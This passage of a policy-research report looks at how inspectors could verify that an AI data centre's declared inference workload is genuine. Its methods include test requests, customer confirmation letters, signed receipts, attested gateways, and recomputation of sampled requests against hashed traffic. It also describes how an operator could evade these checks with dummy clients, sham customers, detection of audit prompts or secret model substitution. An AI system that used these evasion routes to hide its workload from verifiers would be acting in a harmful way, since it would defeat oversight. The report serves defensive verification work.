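Intermediaries also make it harder to confirm that users are real. In *protecting against token theft*, Vercel, a web hosting company, describes an attack on the AI assistant for its documentation in April 2026, when traffic rose to about ten times its normal volume and peaked at 1,300 requests a minute. In attacks of this kind, people log in to an intermediary that resells access to them. They may be real users, but the company under attack never deals with them and can't count them.

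The hardest case is a state that directs its own firms or citizens to use a service. Scher and Thiergart argue that, between states, an inspector should assume "there is effectively one customer" who can split a large job into many innocent-looking ones. They doubt that cloud companies' identity checks on customers would work for treaty verification. Cankaya also plans for a government that colludes with all its domestic companies.

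A workable definition would count a request as outside demand if a party that the operator neither owns nor directs started the task and received the result. Staff use should be counted separately. Ownership leaves records, but an operator may direct a customer by telephone and leave no record. Customers in other countries are therefore the most valuable witnesses, because the operator's government has less power over them.

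### What advertisers learned about fake visitors

Advertisers pay for views of their ads, so they have long had to separate people from programs. The Media Rating Council, the American industry body that sets measurement standards, divides invalid traffic into two classes, general and sophisticated. Companies can filter the general class with lists of known crawlers and data-centre addresses. Detecting the sophisticated class takes deeper analysis and often human investigators, because its senders imitate people.

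In 2018 the US Department of Justice charged the organizers of two ad-fraud schemes. One had rented more than 1,900 servers in commercial data centres and leased over 650,000 network addresses, about 340 per server, which it registered as if they belonged to home internet subscribers. Its programs also imitated mouse movements. The other used more than 1.7 million infected computers belonging to ordinary people. These home addresses were genuine, but the owners did not know that their machines were viewing ads. An inspector who counted home addresses would have accepted the traffic from both schemes as real.

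Published detection rates for fake traffic are scarce and vary widely. The Financial Times reported in 2015 that European researchers had used simple bots to view their own YouTube videos 150 times. YouTube's public counter accepted 25 of the fake views, rejecting 83 per cent, but the advertising system run by Google, which owns YouTube, charged the researchers for 91, rejecting only 39 per cent. An operator's own bot filter is therefore weak evidence that its users are real, because the operator sets the threshold and benefits from counting fake users as real.

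Estimates for the whole web differ too. Imperva, which sells protection against bots, estimated that 51 per cent of traffic in 2024 was automated. Cloudflare estimated about 31 per cent in a 2024 report. The companies see different websites and classify traffic differently, and neither can count the programs that its filter mistakes for people. A service used by agents would normally have a high automated share, so an inspector learns little from knowing that a program sent a request.

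### Requests the inspector sends

An inspector can buy accounts through ordinary channels and send, say, 1,000 unannounced requests over a month. The inspector knows exactly when each request left, what it contained and how long the answer was. The tap should hold a matching fingerprint, and the operator's log should list the request with the right time, token count and type of customer. If the log is wrong about one outside request in 100, 300 tests have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error.

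These tests show that the service is open to outsiders and that the operator records their requests properly, but they can't show that anyone else is using it. The 256-GPU pod in the earlier examples completes around 80 million requests a day, and confirming that 1,000 of them are genuine doesn't establish whether the rest are.

Test requests also let the inspector measure delays without relying on the operator. If the first word arrives as quickly at the declared peak as in the quietest hour, the inspector can ask how many machines were serving at each time. Equal delays alone don't show that the declared peak is false, because the operator may have added machines to handle it.

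The operator might also recognize the tests. In *the unverifiable model trust optimisation*, Anera Labs warns that a provider secretly substituting a cheaper model could spot public audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Inspectors should write varied prompts on everyday subjects and replace their accounts regularly. Scher and Thiergart raise a more basic difficulty, because they expect states to keep their most capable models for internal use, where no outsider can open an account. They suggest that an auditor might send queries through an employee's account instead, but the operator would then know which account to watch.

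### Addresses and accounts

Independent carriers can report how many networks exchange data with a site and which countries those networks are in. This would expose an operator whose users were all in a few rented server halls, unless the declared service was for agents, which often run in such places. Mobile carriers put many subscribers behind one IP address, and one person may use several addresses in a day, so the number of addresses is a poor estimate of the number of people. If a company's relays combine users' connections, the carrier has to measure on the users' side of the relays.

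An account's history is harder to invent later than a current customer list. At the start of an agreement, the operator could give the inspector a hash of its complete customer list, including each account's opening date, so that it could not later add backdated accounts. An inspector who later sampled accounts could check whether they were on the original list, and ask about any sudden wave of new accounts that used a lot of computing. This method would not detect fake accounts that the operator created before signing the agreement.

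New accounts are cheap. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the market in fake accounts, found in 2025 that passing a text-message check cost an average of $0.26 with an American phone number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. If each account sent 20 requests a day, the 256-GPU pod would need four million accounts. At the American price, they would cost about $1 million, compared with $12 million for the pod. Payment histories cost more to fake, but they can still be faked, as invented sales in corporate fraud have shown.

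### Client receipts

A customer's software could sign a receipt for each answer it receives. It would calculate a hash of the answer, add the time and sign both with its private key. The inspector would collect a sample of these receipts and compare their hashes with those from the tap. A match would show that the holder of the key received the data that crossed the link.

The two hashes match only if they cover the same bytes. In Cankaya's simplest design, the tap fingerprints raw slices of traffic without detecting the boundaries between answers, and the operator supplies a list that maps slices to answers. The trusted facility that examines the stored data would have to rebuild each answer from the slices before comparing it with the receipt.

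Anyone can create a signing key, so an operator who runs dummy clients can produce as many valid receipts as it needs. A receipt is stronger evidence if someone independent vouches for the key. Phone makers can already certify that a key sits in a genuine device running an unmodified app. If a phone sends 40 requests a day, faking 80 million requests a day would take two million phones, or about $200 million at $100 each. That is far more than the accounts would cost, but a state could ask citizens to install the app on phones they already own, and it might control a phone maker. Phone receipts also can't confirm requests from business customers, because those come from servers.

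### Attested gateways

The inspector could also ask for an attested gateway, an entry machine whose hardware signs a statement of which program it is running. According to Aarne, confidential computing can already show what code runs inside a chip's protected area. If the gateway ran a program that both parties had approved, it could check receipts, count requests in each declared category and give the inspector only the totals.

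Existing services use attestation mainly to reassure the customer about the machine. In the *Verification Guide* from the computing marketplace io.net, the customer sends a fresh random number and checks that the signed reply contains the same number, which rules out an old recording. The customer also checks a report that the machine's hardware is genuine. The inspector learns nothing about the customer from these checks.

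Attestation also covers only the program it names. *Trust, but verify* (2025) notes that proving a certain model runs in protected hardware doesn't prove that the server uses it to answer internet requests. Similarly, an honest gateway can't show that the cluster has no other entrance, which takes physical inspection. Cankaya adds that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to withstand foreign governments or their own. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), attestation works well when one cluster serves the model but faces structural problems when the work is spread over machines in several jurisdictions. A gateway is therefore good for counting requests, but the inspector still has to ask the customers who they are.

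### Asking the customers

*AS 2310* sets out the procedure for auditors who write to a company's customers. The standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of American listed companies, and applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor chooses which items to confirm, sends the requests to the outside party and receives the replies, without the company under audit handling any of the correspondence.

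Several auditing rules on confirmation requests suit an AI inspection. A blank form that asks how much the customer bought may give better evidence than one that states a figure and asks the customer to confirm it, though fewer people answer blank forms. The inspector should therefore ask a firm how many tokens it used in May without mentioning the operator's figure. An auditor who knows that a respondent has a motive to mislead must consider that when choosing whom to ask. A spoken answer doesn't count as a reply. Warning signs include a reply from a different address than the one the request was sent to, a missing signature, or no copy of the original request.

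The standard also bars auditors from sending confirmation requests through an intermediary whose safeguards the company can override. That would rule out a cloud reseller owned by the operator. Letters that ask for an answer only if something is wrong are not enough on their own, because silence can mean agreement, indifference or a dead address. An email asking millions of chatbot users to object if they had never used the service would have the same flaw.

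Auditors often fall short of these rules. Before the current version took effect, PCAOB inspectors found that some auditors had not verified where electronic replies came from, according to the Jim Hamilton blog (2023). An SEC notice also mentions enforcement cases against auditors who failed to keep control of the confirmation process. Inspectors dealing with a state should expect more difficulty.

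Honest replies matter more than a large sample. If invented customers account for 5 per cent of tokens and none can produce a convincing reply, a sample of 60 customers, weighted by tokens, has a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one. If half of them have an accomplice who answers the inspector's letter, the inspector needs about 120, and if all of them do, no sample is large enough. Asking customers for some of the answers they kept, as well as their usage logs, makes lying more work.

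For a business service, the inspector can send fewer letters, because a few large customers may send most of the requests. Consumers are far more numerous, and most won't answer a letter from a foreign inspector. When a customer doesn't reply, the inspector should look for other evidence, such as a payment or a phone receipt, and leave that customer's tokens unconfirmed if there is none. A reply that contradicts the operator's figure may result from a clerical error, since firms often have several accounts. Cankaya recommends that the parties agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more information, that ends with the mismatch being attributed to either error or cheating.

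### Checking users without naming them

Operators will object that these checks expose their customers. People tell chatbots about their health, money and legal troubles, and a list of the firms and ministries that rely on a foreign AI service would be valuable to an intelligence agency. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could compromise sensitive information and centralize power. Data protection laws may also forbid operators from giving customer records to a foreign government.

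An inspector who samples 400 customers from eight million learns only 400 names, or none if a neutral body writes to the customers and reports only the results. Both sides would have to trust that body not to leak the names or change the answers, and the auditing rule on intermediaries applies to it.

Carriers and operators could also report totals. For example, a neutral party could scramble account names with a secret key, count how many different accounts appear each month and publish the count by country. No names would leave the operator in readable form, but fake accounts would raise the count just as real ones do.

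Anonymous credentials address part of that problem. An issuer, such as a bank, checks a person's identity once and signs a digital credential with a blind signature, a technique the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the early 1980s. The issuer signs the credential without seeing its final form, so neither the issuer nor the AI service can connect a request to the person. The service can still verify that the signature is genuine. If the issuer is honest and gives each person one credential a month, the inspector can count credentials to get an upper limit on the number of people.

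That condition is hard to meet. A state that controls the issuer can give credentials to people who don't exist, and real people can sell or lend theirs. The inspector could accept only issuers in other countries, but that would exclude most domestic users. The number of credentials is also a poor check on the number of tokens the operator declares, because one person's agents may use more tokens than a thousand people who only chat. A limit on requests per credential would reduce this problem but inconvenience heavy users.

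### How much demand an inspector could confirm

No published trial appears to have applied these checks to an AI service, so any figure for how much use they could confirm together is a judgment. The table gives one for a hypothetical service that sells mainly to businesses. A use counts as confirmed if evidence from outside the operator supports it.

| Declared use | Share of tokens | Best evidence | Share of all tokens confirmed |
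|---|---|---|---|
| Large business customers | 45% | Blank-form replies, customers' own logs | 35–40% |
| Resellers and small firms | 20% | Resellers' records, sampled replies | 8–12% |
| Paying chatbot users | 10% | Payments, receipts, credentials | 4–7% |
| Free chatbot users | 10% | Receipts, address counts | 1–3% |
| The operator's staff and agents | 15% | Interviews and work produced | None, as it is not outside demand |
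| Total | 100% | | 48–62% |

If the same rates held for a service with 35 per cent free users, 25 per cent paying users and only 15 per cent large businesses, the confirmed total would fall to about 29–47 per cent. More than half of an honest consumer company's demand could therefore go unconfirmed, so the inspector should compare a site with similar services before treating a low figure as suspicious.

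Confirming that 55 per cent of tokens went to real outside users would rule out the possibility that nearly all the site's users were invented, unless the customers were accomplices. It would not rule out a large training run at a large site, where the chips said to be producing the other 45 per cent could be more than enough for one.

The value of confirming that a customer is real also depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids only pre-training, whether the chips wrote the answers matters more than who read them, because a chip writing a genuine answer for a sham customer is not pre-training a model at that moment. Confirmation still helps, because if a real customer kept useful answers, that is evidence that a model produced them. If the agreement also restricts later stages of training, the customer's identity matters in itself, since a sham customer could collect the answers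 as training material.

These checks also increase the number of people who must keep the secret. Cankaya reasons that a state that wants to stay hidden will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm exposure would do it exceeds the expected gain. Dummy clients on rented machines may need only a few engineers. Sham firms that answer letters, keep logs and pass interviews also need finance staff and managers, in several companies and preferably in several countries. Baker and colleagues note that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. An inspector should therefore give the customers' employees, as well as the operator's, a safe way to report.

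## Re-running sampled requests

Payments, receipts and letters to customers help show who asked for an answer. To test whether the declared model wrote it, an inspector can run the request again on trusted machines, a method called recomputation. Repeating every request would take a second data centre, so the inspector picks a few at random from the records that the taps have fingerprinted. The operator doesn't know which records the inspector will pick, so any false record might be caught.

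### The protocol step by step

Cankaya and colleagues designed the fingerprinting, and Cankaya's system overview describes the later checks. One request goes through six steps:

1. **Tap.** The request enters a monitored group of machines, and the answer leaves over the same link. The tap copies both, together with everything else on the link, such as file transfers and administrators' commands.
2. **Hash and timestamp.** The tap sends out one hash for each group of packets. Both parties note when it arrives, because a tap that wrote its own timestamps could hide information in their last digits. The operator keeps the data and a list of which answers belong to which hashes.
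3. **Random challenge.** Days or months later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and sends the list to a sealed facility over a one-way line.
4. **Disclosure.** The operator gives the facility the data behind those hashes, the model's weights and the settings it used. The operator, the inspector and a third party each have their own computers there, and all three sets receive identical copies.
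5. **Re-run.** Each set checks the data against the hashes, runs the declared model on the recorded prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer. It can also check that the model is on an approved list.
6. **Pass or fail.** The facility releases a verdict only if all the computers agree. A clean verdict need contain only the hashes that the computers checked.

A check can go wrong in three ways. If the operator can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have declared false settings, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the work may not have been what the operator claimed. If the computers disagree with each other, nothing leaves the facility and the parties investigate. A computer rigged to cause such disagreements could leak one bit of information with each one, so Cankaya wants the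 parties to agree on a maximum number of faults.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example of tracing a hash back to requests, in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. To answer a challenge to the first hash, the operator has to supply both prompts and both answers. Hashing every packet separately would keep each check small but produce an enormous number of hashes. One hash for a whole month would need almost no storage, but checking it would mean repeating a month of work.

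The facility needs fast AI chips for the re-runs, but neither side can fully inspect them. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer give the fast chip its inputs and withhold the result the operator claimed. The chip then can't copy that result and has to do the calculation.

### What happens to cover traffic

Dummy data made of random bytes fail the check because no declared model and prompt would reproduce them. Answers from a small model also fail if the operator has declared a large one. An honest operator who pads a link for confidentiality could generate the dummy data from a declared formula so that the facility can reproduce them.

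Recomputation can't replace checks on customers, because the facility can reproduce a permitted model's answers even when the questions came from the operator's own scripts rather than from users. If an agreement also forbids certain uses, the facility has to screen the content of the answers, and Cankaya lists the reliability of screening software as an open question.

An answer that the declared model wrote months ago would also pass, although the chips did no new work. Cankaya suggests that the operator could also record compressed intermediate results from each run, combined with fresh random numbers from the inspector. The operator couldn't prepare these records in advance, so it would at least have to run the model over the old text again.

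### Why the same request can give different answers

Chips round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order depends on how many requests the serving software processes together, and it also differs between chips. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these tiny errors can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and gave 80 different answers.

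Their method avoids this problem by reading the recorded answer instead of writing a new one. The inspector's machine processes the prompt and the answer in a single pass and works out which token the model would have produced at each position, given the recorded text before it. One mismatch therefore doesn't affect later positions. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use the same approach in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* to protect a company's models from theft, and say that reading is three to ten times as fast as writing.

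Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the operator also has to record the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. The model gives each possible token a score, the software adds a random amount determined by the seed, and the token with the highest total wins. The inspector repeats this and calculates a penalty:

penalty = highest total − total of the recorded token

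The penalty is zero if the recorded token is the one the inspector's machine would have chosen. If the winning total is 8.31, rounding could explain a recorded token with a total of 8.30, but it is a poor explanation for one with a total of 3.00.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion weights, with about a million tokens for each setup. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched when re-run. After 300 tokens, the method could tell the claimed model from a copy whose weights had been rounded to four bits to save memory. The separation was almost perfect even with false alarms limited to 1 per cent of samples from the claimed model. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, or about 3 to 12 answers of average length in Nixon and colleagues' trace.

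The method was less sensitive when the honest comparison data came from several kinds of chip. With this mixed data, it failed to detect a small change in how randomly the software chose tokens for the largest model. Neither group tested speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject, although many services use it.

Rinberg and colleagues' false-alarm figures are harder to use because the body of their paper gives a rate of 0.01 per cent of honest tokens, while the abstract gives 1 per cent. If errors were independent, about 4 per cent of honest 410-token answers would contain a flagged token at the lower rate and about 98 per cent at the higher one. It is therefore safer for an inspector to count mismatches over the whole answer than to fail it for one odd token. An honest 410-token answer would have about eight mismatches, while text that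 the declared model didn't write would probably have far more. Tolerant checks should therefore catch crude cover traffic easily, but small departures from the declared settings are harder to detect.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that inspectors can require exact matches instead of accepting approximate ones. Its experiments suggest that an inspector can exactly reproduce the results of common serving software if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. With these records, a program can imitate the chip's rounding, so the re-run doesn't need the same hardware. Tolerant checks can miss undeclared work that the operator processed in the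 same batch as a declared request, whereas an exact check uses the rounding errors as evidence of what was in the batch.

Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real services use many kinds of chips and software. Both views could be right, since a treaty could require operators to keep records that no ordinary customer could demand. An inspector could use the tolerant check, which takes less work, on most records and save exact re-runs for the suspicious ones. Some information could still leave the site without either check detecting it.

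### How many requests to check

If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of records are false and the inspector checks 300, the chance that none of them is false is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The table shows other cases. Its last two columns assume that every check passed.

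| Checks | Chance of finding one if 1% are false | Chance of finding one if 0.1% are false | Largest false share still plausible (95% confidence) | The same share of 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% | 5,900 |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% | About 2,000 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0.30% | 600 |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 0.10% | 200 |

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the site, so the same 300 are enough for 80 million requests a day or 8 billion. The checks also take little compute. With an average of 5,850 prompt tokens and 410 answer tokens, 300 requests contain about 1.9 million tokens. One of DeepSeek's eight-GPU servers would process them as input in under half a minute, and equipment a hundred times slower would take about 45 minutes.

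The inspector needs about twice as many checks if only half of them would detect a false record. The formula also counts all records equally, although a few could account for most of the declared chip time. If 0.1 per cent of requests were false but made up 10 per cent of declared chip time, a random sample of 300 requests would probably miss them. A sample weighted by chip time would almost certainly include some. The last column of the table assumes this weighting.

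Some alarms will be mistaken, as in traffic tests, so an inspector may want more than one. Rinberg and colleagues calculate how many messages an inspector would have to check to find 1,000 bad ones. If a service sends a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages, and 1 per cent of them are bad, it takes about 108,000 checks to be 99 per cent confident of finding that many. That is only about 0.02 per cent of the day's traffic.

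### Accounting for the rest of the site

Even if every sampled answer is genuine, the chips may have had time for other work. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough records pass, the operator can't have had spare capacity for hidden work. Their argument holds only if the declared requests would have kept the site busy, so the inspector also needs the chip-time accounts used to check power and billing records.

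Re-running requests makes those accounts more accurate. In SemiAnalysis' figures, one GPU's output varied about thirtyfold, mainly because of batch size, which is one of the settings the operator has to record for an exact re-run. Cankaya expects re-runs could show how heavily the work used the chips, because a false batch size would usually produce different rounding errors.

Idle chips remain the larger problem. If 3,000 checks all passed at a site with 200,000 GPUs, false records could still account for the time of about 200 GPUs. But if about 18 per cent of the site's capacity were spare, as in DeepSeek's service, there would be no records to check for about 36,000 GPUs' worth of time.

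Cankaya suggests filling the memory of idle machines with random data and then asking for pieces of it at short notice. A machine that answers correctly and quickly enough has no room for a model. He estimates that filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its drives hours. The inspector would also have to check that no other machine was supplying the answers.

### Compared with bandwidth caps

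Unlike a bandwidth cap, recomputation can show that an approved model wrote the answers, and it exposes dummy data that would fit under a cap. If the taps surround each pod, the accounts can also reveal unexplained time inside it, which Lucid's design doesn't try to cover.

In return, the operator has to put its weights and its users' conversations into a facility that contains its rival's computers. Cankaya would build this facility inside the operator's data centre, perhaps with only three racks, so that no secret data leave the site even in encrypted form. He requires that practically nothing leak from it to the inspector. Building one in every data centre creates many facilities to guard, while sharing one among several means that secret data have to travel to it. The operator also has to keep seeds, settings and plain data for every request, including the great majority that nobody will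 check.

For an agreement that restricts only large pre-training runs, caps are the better first step because they are simpler and reveal less. Recomputation is more useful where the cap has to be loose, as at sites that serve images, or where the agreement restricts particular models or uses. The parties can start recording before the sealed facility exists, because the taps collect only fingerprints. Operators could store the matching data from the first day and answer challenges once the facility is ready.

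### What exists by late 2026

Researchers have built several of the parts, but no published test appears to have run the whole protocol in a working data centre. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their tap in software at about 39 megabits a second. Cankaya estimates in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that a site with 100,000 GPUs would need 400 gigabits a second, about 10,000 times that rate. Commercial network equipment already handles such speeds, so the untested part is the combination of components that lets two rivals check each other.

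The software for re-running requests is more developed. Karvonen and colleagues released code for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and used their method to check outside companies that serve an open model. Cankaya released a program that reproduces the rounding errors of several Nvidia GPU models, but he has not yet optimized it for speed and has demonstrated it on a model of only 4 billion weights. Cankaya and colleagues also report that DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that gives identical results whatever the batch size, supposedly with little loss of speed.

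The sealed facility exists only as a design. Its closest precedents come from nuclear arms control, where a system called CIVET analysed radiation readings from warheads and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed. But CIVET ran simple software on simple hardware, and Cankaya notes that people have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and have failed for anything more complicated than very simple chips.

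Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the facility unnecessary, because they would let the operator prove, without showing the inspector the weights or the text, that a model produced an answer. One GPU took 803 seconds to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens through a model of 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues consider such proofs impractical, because proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take about 18 days. Cankaya proposes proving a single pass over the finished text instead, and only for sampled requests. By his estimate, 100 GPUs could then produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out a false share above 0.028 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But existing proof systems calculate with whole numbers and don't reproduce a chip's rounding errors, and nobody has shown that they could do so with an acceptable amount of computation.
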